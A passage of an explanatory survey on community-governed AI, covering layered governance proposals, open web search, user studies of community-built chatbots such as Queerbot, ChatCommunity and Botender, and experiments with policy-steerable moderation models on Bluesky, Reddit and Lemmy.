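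Their blueprint uses terms from carpentry. The foundation is the general model, and the surface is a particular application, such as a hospital's chatbot. Between these layers they add a "subfloor" of shared data, adapted models, audits and rules for one field, which a non-profit, a union or a local government would own. In one of their three invented cases, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects and accents to adapt a shared speech-to-text model for doctors' notes, and each clinic decides with its own patients whether to use it. In another, writers and publishers join together to demand payment from model developers, because a single writer has too little leverage. In the third, hotlines and spot checks are set up to catch fraud-detection software that wrongly declines card payments.

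In the dam case, the blueprint would put a federation of local archives in charge of a transcription model for regional dialects and a rule about naming people accused of crimes. The families and the labourers' descendants would build their own chatbots on top. This handles unequal resources better than an open upload page, because the families would not have to find someone to make a transcription model. There would also be fewer disputes, since the rule on names would apply to everyone.

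The drawback is that the federation becomes powerful. Suresh and colleagues concede that a subfloor with a wide remit could concentrate power again, and that companies could use one for participation-washing. They leave open how to draw the boundaries between subfloors and who would be responsible when a fault in the foundation reaches a patient. Their case studies are also hypothetical, although they discussed each one with an expert in the field.

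The two plans differ most on what to do about the company that owns the base model. Suresh and colleagues leave it in place and give communities somewhere to organise and bargain with it. Mitra and colleagues want to abolish Big Tech eventually, and regard anything less as open to capture. Whether the layered plan is enough depends on what communities need to change. Communities can fix a bad transcription of a dialect on the subfloor, but the company can undo the work of every layer above its model by withdrawing the model or changing it to suit a government.

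### Open search and the case for pluralism

The European open-search movement shares much of Mitra and colleagues' diagnosis. A CERN participant, whom the founder of the Open Search Foundation approached in 2017, told CERN Courier that search companies profile their users to sell advertising and that they filter results to fit their users' views. The interview also mentions the European Commission's wish to become independent of American technology companies. *Impact and Development of an Open Web Index for Open Web Search* proposes a shared index, run on six principles, that would let developers build many different search engines and give users a real choice.

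Neophytou and Mitra accept that a shared index lowers the cost of starting a search engine, but they distinguish three things people might do with an open system: critique it, copy parts of it into something new, or co-construct the system itself. An open index mainly helps with copying, which they argue cannot put right the harm that a dominant platform does. If Google sexualises women of colour in its results, a separate search engine with better results does not change Google's. It would also be wasteful for every community to build its own search engine.

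This argument also applies to their own proposal. An open platform that communities rebuild together would also begin as a small alternative to Google, and as long as most people stayed with Google, they would see the same results as before. Co-construction would avoid the duplicated effort, since communities would share a single platform. But to reach Google's users, it would need a very large audience or a way to force Google to open up, such as regulation.

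The movements also differ in how they handle disagreement. The Open Search Foundation planned to launch its #FreeWebSearch Charter on 29 September 2025, according to OpenWebSearch.eu's *Announcing #FreeWebSearchDay2025* (2025). The charter's ten principles include transparency, privacy, equal access, plurality of perspectives and democratic control. In OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Search Foundation e.V*, Christine Plote, a member of the foundation's board, describes trust, diversity and transparency as cornerstones of web search. Mitra and colleagues object that presenting many viewpoints can put oppressive and emancipatory politics on an equal footing. They call this algorithmic bothsidism, a term Mitra had applied in 2024 to research that tried to balance search results between left and right. Mitra argued that such research reduces politics to a single left-right scale, assumes that both ends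 deserve the same exposure, and makes it seem normal for the owners of search engines to steer public debate.

A pluralist could use the last of these points against Mitra and colleagues, since a platform that deliberately raises marginalised voices is also steering debate. They would presumably answer that communities, not the owner, would be doing the steering, but that difference matters only if the governance works. Pluralism does not require equal exposure for every claim, and the charter also has a principle on protection against disinformation. In the case of the dam, pluralism gives clearer guidance, which is to show both collections and say who made each. A rule of siding with the oppressed is little help when both groups were poor, although it does give a good reason to stop relying on the company's anniversary book.

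Mitra and colleagues have a stronger complaint about whom the European projects serve. About 85% of the world's population lives in the Global South, and the builders of a search engine based on European values and law have no particular duty to them. Mitra and colleagues still expect digital sovereignty to attract far more money than emancipation will, and hope to use some of the technology it funds.

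### Objections and replies

**Hostile groups can build too.** A platform open to the labourers' descendants is also open to people who want to harass them. Mitra and colleagues agree, and point to app stores, which have carried apps that enable racial surveillance, while Apple, at the White House's request, removed an app for tracking immigration agents. They argue that democratic governance must limit what communities may build. It must remove child sexual abuse material quickly and have the judgement to handle cases like the "Napalm girl" photograph, which Facebook took down in 2016 and then restored. They recognise that this moves the difficulty to the governing body, because a censor could use the same machinery that removes a hateful collection, and they leave this problem to future research. Suresh and colleagues have the same worry about people who adapt models for abuse, and have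 no solution either.

**Users may be overwhelmed.** When large numbers of people left Twitter for Mastodon in 2022, they had to choose a server first, and many felt unable to judge which to trust. Mitra and colleagues respond that the platform must stay easy to use, keep a consistent experience and avoid giving users responsibilities they do not want. That probably means good defaults, with the open parts of the platform available to those who look for them. Most people would then use defaults chosen by a minority, so control over the defaults would matter more than the number of tools on offer.

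**Participation is slow.** A company can change its ranking overnight, while the two groups in the valley might argue for a year about one cassette. The proposal would save some time, because communities can reuse each other's tools or build their own without waiting for agreement. The scheme for combining work without asking would save more, and Suresh and colleagues would do the shared work once for a whole field. None of this helps much with rules that everyone must share, and some harms need a response before a community can meet. Mitra and colleagues' demand for the prompt removal of the worst material implies a standing body that can act before consulting.

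A related doubt is whether people will take part at all. Mitra and colleagues call this doubt cynical and respond that communities have long resisted oppression by adapting everyday technology. They have, but those people were solving their own immediate problems, which is very different from serving on a committee about a search index.

**Protocols reproduce existing hierarchies.** In a 2022 piece on the whiteness of Mastodon, Justin Hendrix and J Flowers argued that open protocols do not in themselves challenge the social hierarchies they come out of. Mitra and colleagues accept the point and add that many of the supposed benefits of protocols rest on a belief that market competition leads to better results. Mitra had earlier written that decentralised technology is not enough to make online spaces safe for marginalised people. The remedy Mitra and colleagues propose is governance with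 an explicit commitment to emancipation. However, their demand that communities be free to build competing artefacts also relies on competition, and groups with more money and more programmers usually compete better. The demands for equal footing and for pay are therefore essential to the proposal, because a platform that met only the other four could easily favour groups that were already strong.

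**Somebody has to decide who the oppressed are.** In 2025 Mitra wrote that platforms should abandon neutrality between oppressor and oppressed, but that their owners should not have the power to define which is which. Mitra and colleagues suggest that critical scholarship can help to separate people who face structural oppression from those who borrow its language, such as men's rights activists. That would give scholars considerable authority, which is hard to reconcile with Freire's insistence on trusting the people. It also does not settle cases in which a group is weak in one respect and strong in another, such as the valley families, who lost their land but, unlike the labourers, had once owned some.

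The gap may be narrower than it looks. A platform can let people build, reuse or compete without knowing who is oppressed. It needs to know only when it hands out money, picks a default or removes someone's work. Different bodies could make those decisions, giving reasons and allowing appeals, so that no single group of owners or scholars would decide who counts as oppressed for every purpose.

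## User studies of assistants and retrieval tools designed by communities

Researchers have built working tools like the valley's imaginary history chatbot, in which ordinary members choose the sources or write the instructions. They have tested these tools with small groups, mostly for a few hours or days.

### Queerbot and its sources

Queerbot, the chatbot for LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, came out of three rounds of work that began in March 2025. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* first reports interviews with ten people aged 21 to 24, most of them students. Eight said that when a post upset them, they looked through the comments to see whether anybody had objected. An asexual interviewee said this hardly ever worked for them, because supportive comments about asexuality barely exist outside asexual people's own spaces. They had also given up arguing with strangers, which they compared to giving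 free lessons to people who don't care. The paper treats this as a practical kind of hermeneutical injustice, because people could not get at the community's good explanations in the middle of a hostile thread.

Eight people, two of whom had been interviewed, then sketched possible tools in three workshops. They wanted to describe themselves in their own words instead of filling in a form, and to edit any information the tool held about them. They also wanted the tool to point them to real groups.

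The resulting chatbot uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and draws on four stores of text. The first is a list of statements about the user, such as an identity or opinion. Each starts with a confidence score of 2, which rises or falls as the user talks to the bot, and the software deletes any statement whose score reaches zero. The second holds summaries of past conversations, which users can agree to share with each other. The third holds excerpts from books, films, websites and community groups, and the fourth holds full texts, including gender theory and articles by members of local LGBTQ+ communities.

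Queerbot users pick one of four modes. In the first, the bot asks questions to get to know the user. Support mode looks for similar experiences others have shared and recommends groups or books. Discussion mode brings in theory and community writing. Ally mode drafts several replies in different tones to an ignorant or hostile post, and the user decides which to use.

Eleven new people tried Queerbot in groups of two or three. Beforehand, they sent the researchers journal entries, old posts and resources that had helped them, which the researchers loaded into the system. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants copied posts from a mock social network into the chatbot and discussed its responses. One man was reassured to learn that somebody had already taken the path he had in mind. Others wanted background on subjects like surrogacy, or help finding the weak points in their own arguments.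 A trans woman said she answered transphobic posts for the sake of any teenager who might be reading. One participant found the bot's sympathy a little hollow compared with that of real people.

Participants wanted the community to run the collection because they trusted queer people to choose sources that supported them. They also wanted protection from hostile outsiders, who might add material of their own. One participant pointed out that someone still unsure of their identity can hardly be expected to fact-check a chatbot.

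The second reason is a strong argument for checking sources before anyone sees them, but a weaker one for community control, because a clinic or a charity could also do the checking. The team made community vetting one of its design goals, but it built and tested only a way to contribute sources. The paper describes no procedure for rejecting a source, or for handling cases where one member treasures an article that another finds insulting. The team also warns that any collection will favour common experiences and may hide rarer ones.

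The evaluation favored Queerbot, because participants judged a bot that the researchers had just filled with the participants' own material, and they had no other chatbot to compare it with. Most participants were students in northern Taiwan, and nobody used the bot in daily life. Queerbot handled only text, although hostile posts are often memes or short videos.

### A controlled comparison

Queerbot's workshops could not show whether the community's sources made the answers better. The closest thing to a controlled test of this involved people learning data science, who were not recruited as a marginalised group. In *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026) were worried about how chatbots affect the communities whose knowledge they use. After ChatGPT appeared, people posted far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer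 site for programmers, and its traffic fell by about a million visitors a day. If a chatbot answers from a community's posts without sending people back, the community could gradually get fewer new posts.

ChatCommunity draws on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve data problems and publish their code with explanations in notebooks. The researchers took 36,945 notebooks from four competitions, cut them into passages and stored each passage with its notebook's votes and views. The tool uses RAG, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten passages for each answer. A panel below the answer shows the source posts with their authors' names and pictures, and another lets the user sort posts by relevance, votes or views. Kaggle's members did not design the tool, but the researchers added the names after early testers complained that contributors got no credit.

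Twenty-eight learners took part, mostly graduate students, and 20 of them were at the researchers' own institution. Each did four tasks of up to 13 minutes with a different kind of help each time, in an order that varied between people. The four kinds of help were ChatCommunity, a version with the same retrieval and model but without either panel, GPT-4o without retrieval, and searching Kaggle themselves. After each task, the learners rated the help on a scale from 1 to 7.

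| Kind of help | "The information is reliable" | "I felt confident" | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCommunity | 6.50 | 6.43 | 9.5 minutes |
| Same retrieval, no panels | 5.21 | 5.36 | 8.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o alone | 4.64 | 4.57 | 10.0 minutes |
| Searching Kaggle | 5.07 | 3.89 | 11.6 minutes |

Two researchers marked the answers out of six. Learners averaged 5.21 with the panel-free version, 4.00 with GPT-4o alone and 3.32 when they searched for themselves. ChatCommunity scored higher than GPT-4o alone and learners' own searches, but its lead over the panel-free version could easily have been due to chance (one-sided test, p = 0.08). Fetching community posts therefore seems to have raised the marks, while the panels mainly raised trust. The study cannot separate the effect of seeing the sources from that of being able to sort them, because the panel-free version lacked both panels.

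Wang and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of ChatCommunity's answers, so we don't know whether the learners' greater trust was justified, or whether they trusted it more when it was right. Twenty-two learners opened a total of 77 original posts, and ten said they did so to verify an answer.

Other learners relied on popularity. Twelve of the participants stayed on to compare four mock-ups that showed the sources in different ways, and several named votes and views as reasons to believe an answer. One reasoned that a method more people use is probably more suitable. That may be sensible for choosing a statistical model, but in a collection like Queerbot's, a good article about asexuality might get few votes because few readers are asexual, and sorting by votes would then hide a minority's knowledge in its own tool.

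Author names would also be hard to carry over. The learners liked seeing that real people had written the posts, and 27 of the 28 wanted the chatbot to link to their own posts. Most said being cited would encourage them to contribute more, though only two people voted for any posts during the study. In a queer collection, a name beside a story could out its author. A community would need some other sign that a source is sound, such as the approval of a group that readers know.

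The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated. Current models are much stronger and might do as well on a standard data-science question without help. Retrieval would probably still help them with local subjects, but this study did not test that.

### People who would rather not use a chatbot

Everyone in both studies had volunteered to try a chatbot. For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also surveyed people who avoid chatbots. They recruited 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The survey described 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, or relationships. Respondents said whether they had used a chatbot in each one, whether they would, and why.

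LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The estimate is rough because only 13 respondents were not LGBTQ+, and its 95% interval runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. Attitudes differed more sharply among LGBTQ+ respondents. One third of trans respondents felt positive about chatbots in general, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents. Some of that gap may come from recruitment, since in the second round recruiters sought out trans people more actively and accepted only US residents.

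Many of those who did ask a chatbot had no alternatives left. One said it was free but that they would always prefer an actual therapist. Another had not yet come out and so could not ask a friend. A respondent in a religious rural area expected a chatbot to be less biased than her neighbours. Some of those who avoided chatbots had friends to talk to, and others doubted the answers or disliked the flattery. One feared that his questions might reach a government that was tracking trans people. A few, including a woman who said she would be better off talking to a wall, rejected AI completely.

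Hobbs and colleagues recommend that chatbots refer people to sources that communities maintain, and suggest RAG as one way to do this. They also point to Skobot, a robot that the Anishinaabe inventor Danielle Boyer created in 2021 to connect Indigenous children with their languages. It answers a spoken question by playing a recording of a native speaker, and generates nothing itself.

Community control would not meet every objection and might worsen some. Queerbot keeps a list of statements about its user, the sort of record that the man who feared the government wanted to avoid, and volunteers may protect it less well than a large company would. A tool that openly takes a side would also lose the apparent neutrality that some people like in chatbots. Hobbs and colleagues consider that neutrality an illusion, but it is part of why some respondents felt able to ask chatbots questions. Another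 respondent had met transphobia within the LGBTQ community while looking for affirming material, and a collection drawn from that community could contain it too.

For these reasons, Hobbs and colleagues argue that even a community-led chatbot should be an optional supplement. Nearly a quarter of the trans respondents held very negative views of AI, and better sources would not win over people who object to the technology itself. If an advice line closed because a chatbot was cheaper, those people would have nothing to replace it. But the chatbot was hardly optional for respondents who could not afford a therapist. Keeping it optional means paying for human support as well, so Hobbs and colleagues ask policymakers to deal with the shortages that drive people to chatbots.

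The survey was conducted in English and records only what people said they did, and about half of the respondents lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. It is still a useful corrective to the workshops, because people who think the tool should not exist rarely take part in design sessions.

### Agreeing on what a shared tool should do

Wikipedia uses automated tools to find edits that damage articles. Developers and annotators from outside a community usually choose the examples for testing such tools. Wikibench, a system that Tzu-Sheng Kuo and others published in 2024, let Wikipedia's editors collect and label the examples themselves and discuss the ones they disagreed about. In a field study on Wikipedia, the resulting data recorded where editors agreed, differed or were unsure, and the participants also refined the definitions of the labels. Developers can use such data to tell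 whether a tool is failing on clear cases or on ones that divide the editors.

Wikibench let editors help decide how to judge software, but not what the software did. Members of its team later wrote about communities helping to develop the models, and in 2025 Kuo and others published PolicyCraft, in which people propose rules for their community and test them by voting on concrete cases. *Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a bot on Discord, a chat service made up of separate servers, each with its own members and administrators. Many servers have bots that welcome newcomers or warn people who break the rules, but these bots usually come from outside developers or the few members who can program.

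With Botender, a member describes a task in ordinary English, giving a trigger for when the bot should act and an action for it to take. One group wanted the bot to respond to angry or aggressive language by talking like an old cowboy calming his horse. Whoever wrote the task may have been imagining two friends quarrelling over a game. But a member might also be angry because somebody had just insulted her race, and the bot would then be telling the victim to calm down.

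Botender is designed to find cases like this before the bot goes live. It uses a language model to search the instructions for ambiguous phrases, overly narrow wording, and possible side effects on the community. When it finds a problem, it generates a message that might expose it, runs the proposed bot on that message, and checks whether the reply illustrates the problem. Members see five of the cases that pass this check, which Kuo and colleagues call case-based provocations, and vote on whether each reply is good or bad. If they rewrite the task, the software reruns the saved cases so they can see whether a new repair has undone an old one. Each proposal has its own discussion thread on Discord. By default, a change can go live once three people have voted for it, and members must judge at least one case before voting for it.

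Kuo and colleagues tested Botender's provocations on 90 people recruited online. Each person saw one set of bot instructions with five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases, without knowing which were which. Most thought that Botender's cases revealed more to improve. Participants also agreed more strongly that people might differ over the replies in Botender's cases (an average rating of 3.9, against 3.2 for the ordinary ones). But they were only predicting disagreement, since none of them had to use the bot afterwards.

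In the second study, 31 people on six Discord servers used Botender for five days. The servers ranged from a group of five friends to a student organisation with 429 members, and included a band's fans and a research lab. The participants made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into service. They saved 800 test cases, 95% of which the software had generated. They said that a specific case had prompted 59% of their edits to proposals, and a general concern 37%.

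These figures suggest that the cases led people to revise their first drafts, and participants' comments support this. One realised that she had not described in enough detail when the bot should reply. How much the cases improved the bots is less clear, because no group worked without them and the interface kept them on people's minds by requiring a review of cases before each edit was saved. Each participant also received $100, had to create or edit a proposal every day, and belonged to a group that had to put at least three tasks into service, so the totals are weak evidence of how much people would do unprompted.

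The study found some negotiation within communities. One group hesitated over a joke bot that "gaslit" people after seeing how it dismissed their feelings. In another, some members were uneasy about a task that referred to religion, but accepted it after the test cases convinced them that the bot would stay within bounds. Participants rated the test cases 6.31 out of 7 for revealing possible improvements and 5.45 for revealing differences of opinion. The smallest groups found little to disagree about.

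These were mild disputes among people who mostly liked each other. A dispute over a reclaimed slur would be a harder test, because the members hurt by the word may be too few to win a vote. Botender lets members vote against a proposal, but the proposal needs only a set number of votes in favour to go into service, three by default regardless of the server's size. Wikibench's way of recording disagreement suggests that the community could instead mark the word as contested and have the bot leave it to human moderators.

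### Control, scale and outsiders

The trials are fairly convincing evidence that these tools are usable. People without programming experience could write instructions for a shared bot, and 30 of the 31 Botender participants wanted to keep using it. It is less clear whether they would still control it a year later. Queerbot's makers never put it into use outside the workshop because they lacked the time and resources. Botender's code is public, but the software runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and commercial hosting, so somebody has to pay for both and adapt the bot when the model changes.

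Control also depends on each server's administrators. Only they can install Botender, and they decide who else may edit the bot. The one participant who did not want to keep Botender had higher administrative rights than the others on his server, and thought he should be able to remove a task without a vote. Kuo and colleagues note that a server can allow this by requiring only one vote and letting only one administrator edit. They preferred to design for group decisions, but the administrator chooses the arrangement.

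Larger groups would also strain the process. No server had more than six participants, while the Wikimedia community's Discord server has nearly 10,000 members, many of whom might want a say. One participant expected proposals from many more people to be hard to manage. Others wanted the bot to follow whole conversations, remember facts about members and block messages. A bot with those powers could do more harm than one that posts a bad joke, and three votes would seem too few to authorize it.

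None of these studies measured how the tools affect people outside the group that designed them, though such tools can harm outsiders. Bots that Wikipedia volunteers wrote to reverse vandalism, for example, unintentionally drove away new contributors. Botender's search for side effects is partly a response to that history, but a model's guess about how a newcomer might feel can't replace asking newcomers. Outsiders can also include people whose work a tool uses. Kaggle released the notebooks in ChatCommunity for public use, and most of their authors would probably be pleased to see their names beside an answer. People whose stories are in a collection like Queerbot's would have much more to lose, and they might want to see the tool before agreeing to be part of it.

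## Experiments with moderation models that follow a community's own rules

Botender let ordinary members write instructions for a shared bot. Moderation is a riskier use of the same idea, because a mistake can hide someone's post. A community that wants software to enforce its rules can use a word filter, a classifier with fixed categories, or a policy-steerable model, which is given a written rule with each post and judges whether the post breaks it.

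### One post, three methods

Suppose a member of a Black history group posts an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, with the words "They want this out of our museums." The post does not break the group's rule against images of self-harm.

A word filter searches for words or patterns of characters (regular expressions). In a sample rule from skywatch-automod's *Developing Moderation Checks*, the guide to one such tool for Bluesky, any post containing "buy" and later "followers" gets a spam label. Whoever runs the tool can add exceptions, such as a phrase that cancels the match or a list of trusted accounts, and can send doubtful matches to a person for review. The filter would leave the history post alone because it contains no word about self-harm, but for the same reason it would miss a picture of a fresh cut captioned "bad night". If the group added "scars" to its list, the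 filter would start catching posts about the scars of slavery.

A classifier sorts posts into categories that its makers fixed when they trained it. Bluesky runs automated checks on all images and video with software from a company called Hive, which gives each image 128 scores between 0 and 1 for things such as blood or nudity (Bluesky, 2026). Bluesky's own rules turn some of these scores into labels. A self-harm score of 0.96 or above produces the self-harm label, and a sexual-activity score of 0.90 or above produces the porn label. These checks ignore the text of the post. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) grouped the posts that Bluesky had labelled as self-harm and found a cluster using this same photograph to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. Automation probably caused the mistake, since Bluesky's staff apply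 only about 8% of self-harm labels by hand.

A policy-steerable model that accepts images would receive the photograph, the caption and the group's rule together. The rule might read: "Label images of injuries people have inflicted on themselves. Do not label historical photographs of violence, including slavery." If the model still labelled the post, the group could rewrite the rule and try again that afternoon, whereas it cannot change Hive's categories.

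Fixed thresholds also let harmful posts through. Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled image for each. They judged 36 of these lookalikes harmful, though neither Bluesky nor its published rules had flagged them. Hive scored 22 of the 36 fairly high but below the threshold, which treats a post scoring 0.89 for sexual activity the same as one scoring 0.10. The other 14 scored high in categories that Bluesky's rules ignore. Lower thresholds would catch more harmful images but would also flag more harmless ones. Bluesky points out that people upload half a million posts with images or video a day, so even a 1% error rate could mean 5,000 mistakes daily.

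Bluesky's *hepa (indigo edition)* is public code, but the company runs a private version to protect its methods, so the exact thresholds may have changed. The published rules reproduced 311 of the 336 original labels, so they are probably close.

Most of the rule-breaking posts that Bluesky missed were outside the categories it labels automatically. In 1,000 random posts, Singh and colleagues found 27 that broke Bluesky's rules, and Bluesky had labelled six. Seventeen of the 27 came under labels that staff usually apply by hand, such as "rude" and "intolerant", and Bluesky had labelled none of those. When staff do apply such labels, they typically take more than a week. A steerable model could therefore help most with rules about what people write.

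### CoPE: teaching a model to read the rule

Any chatbot can be given a written rule, but it may still rely on what it learned in training about offensive speech. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to follow the rule instead. The model, also called CoPE, has 9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which they estimate is about 1% of the size of the largest models. It reads a policy and a piece of text and answers 1 if the text falls under the policy and 0 if it does not. Chakrabarti and Willner founded Zentropi, the company that develops CoPE, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

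In their method, which they call contradictory example training, the same comment appears several times in the training data with different policies and opposite answers. For example, a comment calling everyone from a certain country thieves breaks a policy against insulting people for their nationality, but not one that forbids only threats of violence. A model that relied on a general sense of what is hateful would get one of these wrong, so the model must use the text of the policy to get both right. For each subject the team wrote five versions of a policy, from permissive to strict. For some subjects they also made three to five variants of each version, for instance by removing one protected group from the list.

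This works only if the policies are clear. To find vague wording, the team had a language model paraphrase each policy, labelled the same posts under both versions with an AI moderation tool, and read the posts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two versions almost always produced the same labels. They also left out any rule that required the model to judge whether a claim was true or what its author intended.

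They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags. The table compares CoPE with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also received the written policy, and with Google's ShieldGemma, a moderation model with fixed categories.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma |
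|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own data | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos data | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% | not scored |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% |

CoPE matches GPT-4o and is small enough to run on one graphics card, which is an achievement. However, its lead is largest on data that the team collected and labelled itself. The team held back some posts and policies from training, but these came from the same process as the rest. On Ethos, which other researchers built, all three models scored about the same. Someone who only wants to detect ordinary hate speech would gain little from a steerable model. The benefit should appear when a group's rules are unusual, but Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how well a model follows such rules.

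A model trained to follow any policy can also be used to enforce bad ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest licences that forbid mass surveillance, but concede that such terms are hard to enforce.

### ModQ: which rule did the comment break?

CoPE checks one policy at a time, but most communities have a list of rules, and members want to know which one they broke. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) describes ModQ, which receives a comment together with all of a community's rules. One version picks out the relevant passage of the rules, and the other scores each rule and chooses the best match. In training, the team shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, so that the model could not memorise, for example, that rule 3 is usually the broken one.

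The team used about 50,700 comments from 2,264 communities on Reddit and about 40,500 from 413 communities on Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit that publishes its moderators' decisions. They treated the volunteer moderators' decisions as the correct answers. For each type of rule, they averaged two F1 scores, one for comments that broke that type of rule and one for all other comments.

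The version that chooses among rules did best. On Lemmy it scored 0.97 for revealing private information, 0.91 for harassment and 0.90 for hate, but 0.78 for off-topic comments and 0.76 for formatting. On Reddit the order changed, with formatting at 0.84 and private information at 0.76, though the private-information score is based on very few comments. It's hard to say from these data that one type of rule is always easy to automate.

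For comparison, Samory and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program separately on each community's past decisions. On Lemmy, it came within 0.11 of ModQ's score for every type of rule. On Reddit, it did no better than guessing, probably because the data held only about 22 comments per community, against 98 on Lemmy. A community with a long record of decisions may therefore get much of the benefit from counting words, while a new one would gain more from a model that reads its rules.

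ModQ also scored lower on 20 communities and 20 rules that were not in its training data, though it still beat earlier systems on most types of rule. Its most common error was failing to flag comments that moderators had removed. Samory and colleagues recommend using it to flag comments for a person to check.

### Open-weight models and Bluesky's moderators

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would let a community check posts without sending them to a company. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with four commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each open-weight model fits on a single gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The researchers collected English text posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude", "intolerant" or "threat", along with random unlabelled posts. They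 gave each model Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the label and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

The open-weight models caught 81% to 97% of the posts that broke a rule, and the commercial models 72% to 98%. The open-weight models passed 91% to 100% of the harmless posts, and the commercial models 93% to 99%. On "rude", all the models caught nearly all the posts that broke the rule but flagged 4% to 9% of harmless posts. On "intolerant" and "threat", they flagged almost no harmless posts, but most of them missed more of the posts that broke the rule.

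These figures cover only posts on which Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers all agreed. On the full set of "rude" posts, the models agreed with Bluesky 84% to 91% of the time. The humans agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time, so a model can hardly do better on this label.

In the same study, Microsoft's cloud service, which supplied three of the commercial models, blocked hundreds of the posts with its own content filter before the models could answer. Chou and colleagues counted each block as a "yes", which was reasonable for their purpose. But if a community permits a reclaimed slur, the filter might block posts that the community's policy allows. Running a model on the community's own machine would avoid this.

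### Written rules or examples

People who struggle to write a rule may find it easier to point to posts that broke it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested both approaches on 4,000 Bluesky posts containing text and images. Two researchers on the team labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled disagreements. Much of the team also worked on Singh and colleagues' audit, and the two studies report identical rates of harmful posts in their samples, so they are not independent evidence.

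For the written-rules approach, the team gave the models up to 3,000 words of label definitions, principles from Bluesky's guidelines, and detailed notes on what each label covers and excludes. For the other approach, they gave the models ten posts per label that Bluesky had already moderated, plus ten harmless ones. The table shows the results on 1,000 random posts. Precision and recall are for the full written rules.

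| System | Precision | Recall | F1, written rules | F1, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (commercial) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 (commercial) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | none |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's, but nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless, while all of those Bluesky flagged were harmful. A group that especially wants to avoid false accusations might prefer Bluesky's moderation. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so catching one more harmful post raises recall by about four percentage points, and the gap between Gemini and Gemma could easily be due to chance.

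For the best models, examples worked about as well as written rules but took far more computation. Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute with rules and about 10 with examples, because it had to process all the example images each time. Typical examples of each label worked best, while choosing the examples most similar to the post being judged made the models flag too much, particularly as rude.

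The notes on scope and exceptions were the most helpful part of the written rules. Compared with bare definitions, they roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This suggests that a community should spend more time on borderline cases ("news photographs are fine") and less on stating its values. When asked to justify their decisions, the models cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules, though a model's stated reasons are a weak guide to how it decided.

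The team also tested Shieldstral, which was specially trained to accept different moderation policies, much like CoPE. It flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.35. The team did not test CoPE, but the result is a reason for caution about any model tested mainly on sets full of harmful posts. On its own hate-speech data, CoPE had 89% precision and 93% recall. If half of those posts were hateful, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, a stream of 1,000 posts with 27 hateful ones would produce 25 correct flags and about 112 false ones.

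### What a small community could do with this

The best rules for these experiments are ones that can be applied by reading the post alone, such as bans on threats, on publishing addresses or on sexual images. Rudeness is much harder to judge. When Singh and colleagues checked posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, they agreed with only 51% of the labels, partly because nearly all the posts were replies and the checkers could not see the conversation. Majumdar and colleagues looked at posts that one model labelled rude and another labelled safe, and two of the researchers agreed on which model's decision was better in only 40% of cases.

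Many rules that matter to marginalised groups depend on shared understanding. For example, the rules of Blacksky, a Black community that runs its own moderation on the AT Protocol, cover harmful internalised anti-Blackness, and two members could reasonably disagree about whether a joke qualifies. Chakrabarti and colleagues' method needs policies on which people agree about 90% of the time. They suggest this requirement is useful because it forces a group to spell out its criteria. That is true of some rules, but a group could also drop a good rule because it is hard to write down.

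*AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes how Willner made a filter to catch requests to undress people in photographs. It took him about an hour, with his company's software drafting much of the policy. He has worked in content moderation for nearly two decades and sells the software, so a volunteer would probably take longer. He had not yet tried the filter on a second set of data. He thinks writing clear instructions is now the slowest step.

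Testing could take even longer. If 2.7% of posts are harmful, someone must read about 1,850 random posts to find 50 harmful ones, and 50 is a small test. A group can save time by starting from posts that members have reported, but it will miss harmful posts that nobody reported. Volunteers would also have to read a lot of abuse aimed at people like themselves. Willner used an automated agent to collect his examples, partly to avoid reading them.

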